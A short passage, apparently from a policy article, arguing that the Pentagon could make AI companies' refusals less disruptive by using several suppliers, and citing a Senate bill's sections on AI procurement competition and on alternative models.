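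The department can also make refusals less disruptive by using several suppliers. The Senate committee's bill includes sections on competition in AI procurement and on adding alternative models to the Pentagon's AI platform. If those sections worked, the Pentagon would have less reason to punish a company that refused, and that company would have less power over military operations.
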